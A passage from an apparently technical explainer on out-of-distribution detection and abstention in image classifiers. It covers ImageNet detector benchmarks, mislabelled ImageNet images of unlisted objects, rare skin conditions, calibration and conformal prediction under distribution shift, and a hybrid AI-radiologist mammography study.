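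In a small example from Zhang and colleagues' results on 200 ImageNet classes, RegMixup, a related recipe, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%. It also raised the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax maximum from 83.3% to 84.1%, but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. The gap between the two detectors therefore grew from 0.9 to 4.7 points, which a researcher who tested only the ordinary network would have missed.

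To measure how common such interactions are, Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34.2%. The particular pairing of recipe and detector accounted for another 21.1%, far more than either the recipe or the detector alone. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33.4%.

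SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but it was only 5.15 out of 21, so several other detectors beat it on a typical network. SCALE was also one of the less consistent detectors, and its results on the standard network were its best or nearly its best. GRAM came second with an average rank of 6.54, and it lost only 1.7% on average when the recipe changed.

GRAM's success is surprising, because it was among the worst detectors for ResNet-50 in the 2023 benchmark, with 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD ones. The extra test sets may explain much of the difference. GRAM uses early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Digits and artificial images differ from photographs in those patterns. GRAM's high average may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would detect an unlisted species of bird.

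For networks with ordinary training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the detectors that top established benchmarks. For networks trained with newer recipes, they recommend either methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM, or testing several detectors on the network itself. All their main results are for ResNet-50, and they describe a check on transformers as preliminary. Testing on one's own network is the safest option, but it requires a set of unfamiliar images, and the choice of those images affected the study's results more than any other factor.

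## Unlisted objects inside ImageNet: what the detectors miss

Some of ImageNet's validation photographs show unlisted objects, because the people who labelled ImageNet made mistakes. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish with no ImageNet class. The usual ImageNet comparison of detectors treats all the validation photographs as familiar and takes its unlisted objects from other collections. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 validation photographs of unlisted objects, showing 522 kinds of thing, and made them into the test set Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best detector they tried on an ImageNet classifier accepts nearly two-thirds of them as familiar.

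### Verifying the 655 photographs

An earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label. Its annotators decided that no ImageNet class applied to 474 of these and were uncertain about the rest.

Two annotators who knew the full list of classes then independently examined each of the 2,597 images. They had the original label, a description written by GPT-5.4 and reverse image search results. They also compared the image with the classes that a VLM rated closest to it and with those that people often confuse with the original label. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

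| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Unlisted object | Listed object after all | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The second check was necessary because 42% of the 474 images in the first row contained a listed object, even though ReImageNet's annotators had ruled out every class for them.

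Just over half of the 655 images show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The rest show something that resembles the class more loosely, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

### 64.4% or 51%?

Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 30 classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination, DINOv3-7B with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of unlisted objects. EVA02-L accepted 65.0% with its best detector, a difference of four images, well within sampling error for a set of this size. The worst classifier accepted 82.9% even with its best detector.

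The paper's abstract gives a lower minimum of 51% across all combinations. That figure also covers VLMs, which can compare an image with the names of unlisted things as well as the class names. The table gives the lowest result for each approach.

| Approach | Model | Unlisted objects accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet classifier, best of 21 detectors | DINOv3-7B | 64.4% |
| VLM, class names only | SigLIP2-g | 71.8% |
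| VLM, with negative labels from WordNet | SigLIP2-g | 68.9% |
| VLM, with close relatives named by GPT-5.4 | SigLIP2-g | 51.3% |
| VLM, with both lists | SigLIP2-g | 51.2% |
| VLM, with the correct names | SigLIP2-g | 6.0% |

The lowest result is 64.4% among classifiers and 51.2% among all methods a user could run. The 6.0% doesn't count as a detector's result, because getting it requires knowing in advance what the unlisted objects are.

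The WordNet list leaves out words close to the class names, so it is less likely than GPT-5.4's to include "tayra". GPT-5.4's list may also have a small unfair advantage, because the same model described the images to the annotators and may have influenced the names they chose. Performance stopped improving once lists reached about 20 to 40 names per class, and using every name from ten runs made it slightly worse.

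### Why images from the same source are harder

NINCO, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built in 2023 to fix a flaw in older test sets, is the closest earlier test set in purpose. Many of the supposedly unlisted images in the older sets contain ImageNet objects, so a detector that correctly accepts one of these images is marked wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected every image in NINCO and also checked a sample of 400 images from each of 11 older sets. Only 208 of the 400 images from SSB-hard passed, and only 172 of the 400 from Species.

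On the images that passed, EVA02-L's lowest error fell from 33.1% to 24.0% for SSB-hard and from 40.2% to 15.1% for Species. Some of the detectors' apparent failures on older tests were therefore due to flaws in the tests. Such flaws don't explain the failures on Fi-ImageNet-1k, because its annotators rejected any image with a listed object anywhere in it.

EVA02-L accepts 16.9% of NINCO images and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Moving from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, a better network, lowers the best error by 42.5 percentage points on NINCO but only 15.2 on the newer Fi-ImageNet-1k.

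One reason is that people had already judged each image to show a listed class during ImageNet's collection, so the set consists of images that resemble a class closely enough to be mistaken for it. Another is that a detector can pick out images from a different collection by their style, resolution or framing, without using any information about the object. Photographs from ImageNet's own collection process offer fewer such clues, though Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared origin doesn't remove every difference.

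Close biological or mechanical relatives explain only part of the difficulty. Averaged over eight VLMs, MCM, which uses class names alone, accepts 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 60.9% of NINCO, so the looser resemblances are also harder than NINCO. Shared origin and visual resemblance both remain possible explanations, because a sky that someone mistook for wool comes from the same source as the other ImageNet pictures and also looks like wool.

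The 655 photographs make up 1.3% of the validation set and are there because people mislabelled them. The 65% figure is therefore good evidence of how detectors handle convincing lookalikes, but not of how often a detector misses an unlisted object in ordinary use.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and far away

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that such failures follow from what detectors measure. Logit scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between its labels, while distance scores measure how unusual the feature vector is. Neither score gives the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

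Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate on new images from those classes, but when it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the feature vectors for the two animals overlapped almost completely. A network trained on three classes is an extreme case, but the researchers found similar overlaps in a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

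A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an object is unlisted. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard fits three ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them even though everything in the picture is familiar. In tests by Li and colleagues, the logit scores distinguished ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from unlisted objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks they tested were also as certain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

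An ensemble, which measures disagreement among several plausible networks, doesn't remove the problem. With more training images, fewer networks fit the data, so those that remain agree more, even on unfamiliar objects. In a small test with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar objects got worse as training images of those three classes were added.

A natural alternative is to model the familiar images themselves and flag anything improbable. But p(x), the probability density of a familiar image, is only half of what Bayes' rule requires. The odds that an image is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

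p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 a low density, so −2 is scored as unfamiliar. Yet −2 is far more likely to be familiar, because it is even less probable under the unfamiliar curve. Scoring numbers by the perfect model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left of 0, scores larger numbers as less familiar and reaches 92.1%.

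### What a learning guarantee would require

The bad model has the higher AUROC only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the perfect model's would still be 85.5%. The familiar training data are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those data has to produce the same detector for both, and no detector is the best choice in both.

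In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) study the general question of when a method trained only on familiar, labelled data is guaranteed to approach the best detector available to it as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They prove that no method has this guarantee across all possible distributions, and that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is one obstacle. They also prove that learning is possible under some narrower conditions.

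The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still be useful without one. In the numerical example, 85.5% in both cases might be adequate. The proof cannot settle whether the narrower conditions hold for a camera in a factory or hospital, so that has to be tested empirically.

### How much evidence the features contain

A detector can also fail because the network's features contain no evidence that an object is unfamiliar, and a better formula would not help then. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of familiar and unlisted images, then tested it on other images of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because it uses examples that a real detector would not have.

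They treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of unlisted objects, that error was above 5% even for the largest version of DINOv2. But this limit is only approximate, because the oracle draws a flat boundary through the features, and a detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better.

Much of the remaining shortfall came from hundreds of irrelevant directions in the features, which obscured the evidence the features contained. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, choosing the number that worked best for each set of unlisted objects. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for two transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

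The best directions for one test set can be bad for another. With one transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD lowered the AUROC on textures and on plants. The VLM results on Fi-ImageNet-1k show a similar pattern, since SigLIP2-g can recognise nearly all the unlisted objects once it has their names. In both cases, much of the information the detector lacks is about which kinds of unfamiliar images it will be given.

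### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

Developers could supply some of that information by training on examples of unlisted objects. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. They added a third class for everything else and trained it on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not on hamsters and mice. In another test, this kind of training, called outlier exposure, improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

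A detector trained on examples can also look much better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested this by training one version of each detector on half of a dataset of unlisted images and another version on other datasets. They tested both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset. The table gives average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six designs trained on CIFAR-100.

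| Detector | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula with nothing to tune | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on a validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| Linear detector using all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The linear detector looks nearly perfect on ImageNet when it has seen other images from the same dataset. On a new dataset, it beats an untuned formula by only 2.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it is 6.1 points worse than that formula. The gap between seen and new datasets is even larger at the 95% threshold, where the share of unlisted images the detector accepts rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

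A detector tested on separate images can't rely on having memorised individual pictures, but it may still have learned to recognise the dataset. For example, one of the ImageNet test sets contains only plants, so a detector could do well on it by flagging anything whose features resemble those of plants, which would not help with a set of textures.

Lee and Kang checked this explanation with two detectors that both received an image's distances to all the classes. For one detector, they first sorted the distances from smallest to largest, so its input showed whether the image was close to some class, but not which one. On ImageNet, holding out the dataset lowered this detector's AUROC by 3.1 points, compared with 8.3 for the other detector, whose input kept each distance matched to its class. The detector with sorted distances lost less on all 17 networks.

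They also derive a formula for the loss. Take the arrow from the average familiar feature vector to the average vector of the new dataset, scaled to allow for normal variation. Let L be its length and θ the angle between it and the corresponding average arrow for the datasets used in training. A linear detector then loses

L × (1 − cos θ)

of its separation between familiar and unfamiliar images, measured in standard deviations. If L is 2, a cosine of 0.91 means a loss of 0.18, and a cosine of 0.42 means a loss of 1.16. Those were the average cosines for detectors that could not tell which class an image was near and for those that could. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

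Choosing a single constant on a validation set caused no such inflation, so such tuning is not a reason to distrust the OpenOOD rankings. In Lee and Kang's test, though, the validation images came from one of the datasets included in the average. Tuning the constant also changed the AUROC by only 0.3 points or less compared with the untuned formula.

### Unlisted objects in familiar settings

A detector can also miss an unlisted object because of the object's surroundings. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested detectors on images that contained a cue from the training data but no listed object. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, these were landscapes without birds. Detection got much worse when the researchers strengthened the link between cue and label in the training set.

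This can happen because the bird and the background in a Waterbirds image make roughly separate contributions to the logits, which are added together. Suppose a waterbird adds 4 to the "waterbird" logit, a water background adds 3 to the same logit, a land background adds 3 to the "landbird" logit, and a boat adds nothing to either.

| Image | "Waterbird" logit | "Landbird" logit | Softmax maximum |
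| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 4 | 3 | 73.1% |
| Boat on water | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |

The softmax maximum is higher for the boat than for a real waterbird in a forest, so any threshold that accepts the bird also accepts the boat. The largest logit puts them in the right order here, with 4 for the bird and 3 for the boat, but a slightly stronger background would reverse that order.

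The same failure occurred with natural images when ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird". A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence accepts these pictures for the same reason the classifier mislabels them, so it misses the errors it is most needed to catch.

### Cigarette butts among the almonds

Most of these tests use photographs from the web. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, instead used a prototype industrial sorting machine that photographs small objects as they fall in front of a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, including foods such as nuts and grains, and waste such as glass and stones. The researchers handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so the unlisted test images should contain very few listed objects.

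They trained small networks on four tasks, such as telling apart 12 varieties of wheat, and tested 22 detectors. The table gives the average share of unlisted images the detectors accepted at the 95% threshold. "Ordinary photographs" come from ImageNet and three other public collections, and "synthetic images" imitate faults such as camera failure.

| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Ordinary photographs | Synthetic images |
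| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Softmax maximum | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

The softmax maximum accepted more than half of the ordinary photographs, although none of them could plausibly show an almond or a grain of wheat falling through a machine. SCALE, which had the best average rank across the 56 ImageNet networks, did little better. GRAM rejected nearly all of these photographs, but when sorting almonds with one of the two network designs, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

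Krumpl and colleagues also argue that the 95% threshold is too wasteful for a factory, because it throws away 5% of good food. If the machine may reject only 1% of good food, GRAM accepts 54.6% of other foods and 36.9% of non-food objects.

The researchers also tested larger models, including CLIP, which was trained on web-scale data. They report that these models had high error rates and no clear advantage, especially on other foods and non-food objects. Few of CLIP's training images are likely to show single grains against a blue background, so its broad training may cover little of what this task requires. The result is a useful warning about specialised images, but it covers only one VLM and one kind of industrial camera.

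### What an imperfect filter is worth

Far-OOD detection already works well on natural photographs. With its best detectors, EVA02-L accepts under 6% of the images in two of OpenOOD's three far-OOD test sets, and Lee and Kang's untuned formula averages an AUROC of 93.8% on far-OOD images over 11 networks. The sorting machine shows that this success depends on the detector and the setting, and that an object that looks obviously different to a person may not get a very different score.

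The evidence also supports the claim that pretraining improves detection. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of matching networks. In each pair, one network was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was first pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The pretrained network did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k in every pair, by 4.7 points on average. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that more pretraining will soon solve the problem, since DINOv3-7B learned from about 1.7 billion images and still accepts 64.4% of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

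The best argument for using a detector is that even an unreliable one can be useful. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images show unlisted objects, all of which the classifier would mislabel. At the 95% threshold, a detector wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar images. The table uses EVA02-L's lowest error on each test set to estimate how many of the 100 unlisted objects it would catch.

| If the unlisted objects are like those in | Caught, out of 100 | Familiar images flagged per object caught |
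| --- | --- | --- |
| The iNaturalist plants | 99 | 5 |
| NINCO | 83 | 6 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35 | 14 |

Flagging 5% of images at random would catch only five of the 100 objects, so even the last row is an improvement. A user in that situation has to make about 15 checks per object caught, including the check on the object itself. The classifier would have mislabelled some of the flagged familiar images, so not all of the checks on them are wasted. Fifteen checks are probably too many for a collection of holiday photographs, but could easily be worthwhile for finding a contaminant in food. Even then, the user would have to plan for the 65 objects that the detector missed.

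## Skin conditions missing from the training set: when a classifier should decline to answer

In one collection of skin photographs, taken by medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii, 26 common conditions made up about 80% of the cases, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest. A classifier with labels only for the common conditions mislabels every patient who has a rarer one, unless it can decline to answer. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested how well a classifier could detect when a patient's condition was one it had not been trained on.

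A condition counted as known if it had at least 100 cases. This left 199 rare conditions, some with only one case. The rare conditions were divided into three groups, so that none appeared in more than one row of this table.

| | Known conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

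A detector therefore can't do well on the test by remembering rare conditions from training. The task is also near-OOD because known and rare conditions both appear in ordinary photographs of skin from the same sites.

### A label for every rare condition

The 1,111 rare training cases give the network some examples of conditions outside the main 26. Guha Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 rare conditions its own label, for 94 labels in total. A single label for all 68 would be simpler, but the conditions have little in common. The probability that a condition is not among the 26 is the sum of the probabilities of the 68 rare labels.

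Their hierarchical loss has two parts:

loss = −ln p(correct label) + λ × (−ln p(correct side)),

where the "side" is either known or rare. Suppose a patient has a rare condition, and the network gives that condition a probability of 0.1, the other rare conditions 0.5 in total, and the known ones 0.4. The first part of the loss is 2.30. The second is only 0.51 before weighting, because the rare side has a total of 0.6. Raising the probability of any rare label lowers the second part, so the network gets some credit for recognising that a condition is rare even if it picks the wrong one. This is useful for the test conditions, which have no labels of their own.

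| Method | AUROC, known against unseen | Accuracy on known conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known conditions only, softmax maximum | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Known conditions only, Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra label | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 extra labels, λ = 0 | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| 68 extra labels, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| 68 extra labels, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |
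| Ensemble of five networks, λ = 0.1 | 83.0% | 76.3% |

Separate labels improve results more than the second part of the loss, which worsens them if its weight is too high. The ensemble combines networks pretrained on everyday photographs with networks pretrained on unlabelled skin photographs. Even the ensemble rates the unseen condition as more familiar than the known one in about one pair in six.

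Training on a larger number of rare conditions also helped. A single network's AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that adding more could raise it further, though each increase brought a smaller gain than the one before.

### Chow's rule

Whether to refer a patient depends on how bad mistakes and referrals are, not only on a detector's score. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label and 0.1 to a dermatologist referral. If the top label has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only if p is above 90%. This is Chow's rule, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea of a reject option to Chow's work in 1970. The same reasoning gave the 80% threshold for the system that predicted rewards.

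Ten made-up patients show the effect of the threshold.

| Top probability | 98% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The answer rate is the share of patients for whom the classifier gives a label.

| Answer if the top probability is above | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error among answers | Total cost |
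| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 2 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 70% | 1 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0.6 |

Error falls from 30% to zero overall, but it rises between the third and fourth rows because, when the threshold goes from 60% to 80%, the classifier refers two patients it had labeled correctly and still answers for the one it confidently mislabeled. Researchers plot error against answer rate to compare classifiers without first deciding how to weigh wrong labels against referrals.

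When a model outlines a tumour instead of naming a disease, it is less clear how much of the image to refer to a reviewer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* points out that referring individual pixels can leave the reviewer with scattered fragments, while referring whole images discards the parts the model got right.

### Calibration

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 95% of the labels to which it assigns a probability of 95% are right.

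Suppose a classifier reports 95% confidence in its labels for 1,000 patients, but only 800 of the labels are right. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a referral 0.1, Chow's rule sets the threshold for answering at 90% confidence. The classifier therefore answers every time, and its 200 mistakes add up to a penalty of 200, compared with 100 for referring all the patients. If its more confident labels are still more likely to be right, the curve of error against answer rate is unaffected, but the 90% threshold gives the wrong point on that curve.

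A calibrated classifier can lose its calibration when it moves to a new clinic. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of when vision-language models should decline to interpret a brain scan, notes that decisions based on a model's probabilities change when the mix of classes changes. For example, a classifier might give eczema 95% and psoriasis 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the ratio of psoriasis to eczema cases is four times as high in the new clinic as in the training set, the same photograph supports odds of only 4.75 to 1. That gives eczema a probability of about 83%, so the classifier should refer the patient.

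The choice of confidence measure matters too. *Answer or Defer?* compares nine measures across five VLMs and three sets of medical questions. The measures differed most among high-confidence answers, the ones a clinician would act on.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label, even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. We call that frequency the hit rate here.

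Suppose the target is a hit rate of 90% and 19 patients with known diagnoses were held out of training. The method scores each of them by one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the classifier did badly. It then sorts the scores and takes the 18th lowest, which might be 0.85. For a new patient, the set includes every condition whose score would be no higher than 0.85, which means every condition with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives eczema 60%, psoriasis 25%, ringworm 10% and acne 5%, the set is eczema and psoriasis.

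The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 19. The score for the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible positions relative to theirs (leaving ties aside). It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the set contains the diagnosis. This is true however good or bad the classifier is, though a bad classifier produces larger sets.

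The 90% is an average over all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested a related version on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The overall hit rate met the target, but the rate was above target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. Calibrating each class separately would fix this in principle, but it requires enough held-out cases of every class, and rare diseases have few.

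Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels, and in some studies the classifier answers only when that set contains one label. Mehrtens and colleagues argue that this is a misuse, and give an example with two possible diagnoses. If the set includes the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients, it could be that 80% get a correct single label, 10% get both labels, and 10% get a wrong single label. It could also be that 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label, in which case all the single-label answers are wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend answering only when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, which is set using held-out cases to guarantee the accuracy of those answers with a chosen probability.

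### When the new patients are different

The counting argument fails if the new patients differ from the held-out ones. For example, a different camera might make the classifier less sure of the right diagnosis, so that 40% of new patients score above 0.85. The hit rate would then be 60%, although the sets would still look ordinary.

Unlisted conditions are a worse problem, because a set of predicted labels can't include a condition the classifier has no label for. Suppose 20% of new patients have such conditions, as in the dermatology collection, and none of the held-out patients did. If the sets include the correct condition for 90% of the other new patients, they include it for about 72% of new patients overall.

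Mehrtens and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training classifiers on tissue slides from three hospitals and testing them on slides from two others, where the hit rate fell below its target. The hit rate also missed its target on slides from the original hospitals when the researchers changed the proportions of healthy and cancerous tissue. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee, but every new site would need its own labelled images.

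*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from patient data instead of images. On a new population, their hit rate fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single label, so about three quarters of patients got a confident wrong answer. The study suggests monitoring the hit rate as an alarm, but this works only once some new patients' true diagnoses are known.

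An alarm that tests only for a change in the data needs no diagnoses, but it is less informative. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined tabular data affected by the COVID-19 pandemic, where hit rates ranged from 12% to 100%. Standard tests detected a change in the data in every task, including those where the guarantee still held.

### Probably wrong, or not on the list

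A classifier may have reason to decline when it can't distinguish between two conditions it was trained on, or when the patient has a condition it has no label for. Guha Roy and colleagues assigned different penalties to these two cases, and a dermatologist checked the penalties.

| True condition | Classifier answers | Classifier abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
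| Unlisted | 1 | 0 |

With these costs, the classifier should answer only if

p(top label is right) > 0.5 + 0.5 × p(unlisted).

Suppose two patients each have a 60% probability of eczema. For the first, the other 40% is on known conditions, so the threshold for answering is 50% and the classifier should answer. For the second, the 40% is on unlisted conditions, which raises the threshold to 70%, so the classifier should refer the patient. The chance of a mistake is the same for both, so the probability of being right is not enough alone to decide whether to answer.

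The ensemble had its lowest total penalty at a threshold where it caught 92% of unseen conditions. But unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the original collection, and they are the only cases where abstaining carries no penalty. At the best threshold for a real clinic, the ensemble would probably refer fewer patients and miss more unseen conditions. The penalties are also rough, since they are the same for a missed melanoma and a missed wart.

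One score can be good at finding one kind of case and bad at finding the other, as with the softmax maximum and GRAM. This table reuses two sets of logits from the earlier energy score example and adds a patient who could have either of two known conditions.

| Patient | Logits | Softmax maximum | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear case of a known condition | 8, 4, 4 | 96.5% | 8.04 |
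| Torn between two known conditions | 8, 7, 4 | 72.1% | 8.33 |
| Unlisted condition | 5, 1, 1 | 96.5% | 5.04 |

The maximum softmax probability flags the second patient but cannot distinguish the third from the first. The energy score flags the third patient but ranks the second as the most familiar of all.

The usual way of testing detectors encourages this. A detector's AUROC improves if it rates photographs of known conditions as more familiar, even those the classifier mislabels, which a good abstention rule should reject. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) attributes the energy score's advantage in detection to this. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compares two scores on a mix of ImageNet photographs and photographs of objects outside its classes. The score that does better on every detection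 measure gives lower accuracy on the images the classifier answers.

A classifier can use two scores with separate thresholds and answer only if an image passes both. An energy threshold of 6 and a softmax threshold of 90% would accept only the first patient in the table. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that using two scores clearly helped with far-OOD images but made little difference with near-OOD ones, which include rare skin conditions. One of the paper's measures picks the best pair of thresholds using the test images themselves, so two scores can never do worse than one on that measure. A clinic has to choose its thresholds in advance, so it doesn't have that guarantee.

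### Abstention that helps the average patient

Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and doctors often treat it with a chest tube. A network trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. Detecting the fluid matters most in these patients, because some have not been diagnosed or treated. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied how abstention affects such groups in five datasets, including these X-rays and Waterbirds.

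Average accuracy rose in all five as the classifiers abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy sometimes fell. These made-up counts show how both can happen.

| Group | Sure and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Sure and wrong | Accuracy on all | Accuracy when sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 600 | 250 | 120 | 30 | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| Minority | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 40.0% | 33.3% |
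| Everyone | 608 | 262 | 134 | 46 | 82.9% | 93.0% |

Abstention removes the two middle columns. These contain most of the majority group's mistakes, but the minority group's mistakes are often confident because the spurious cue, such as a missing tube, is strong evidence for the wrong label, in this case "no fluid". Abstention therefore removes more of the minority's correct labels than its wrong ones, and someone who sees only the last row would think it was working well.

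Jones and colleagues prove a version of this. They define a prediction's margin as the classifier's confidence if the prediction is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. When a group's margins follow a bell curve, or another symmetric distribution that meets a further condition, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

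On the celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a task about pairs of sentences, every group improved, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

They tested a remedy called group DRO, which gives the most weight in training to the group with the highest loss, so that the model performs more equally across groups before it abstains on any images. Abstention then raised the worst group's accuracy in all five datasets. But group DRO needs group labels for training, which for the X-rays means recording who has a chest tube.

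A classifier's performance on small groups is also hard to test. The dermatology test set had only 46 cases with a recorded skin type in the two darkest categories, 28 with known conditions and 18 with rare ones. The ensemble's AUROC on these cases was 94.3%, higher than for any other skin type, but Guha Roy and colleagues warn against drawing confident conclusions from so few cases.

### Who reads the referred cases

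A referral is useful only if someone has time to review it. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 breast-screening examinations. The researchers used half of the examinations to set thresholds and the other half to test a system that classified a mammogram on its own when its confidence was high and otherwise passed it to two radiologists.

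| | Two radiologists for every examination | AI when certain, otherwise two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

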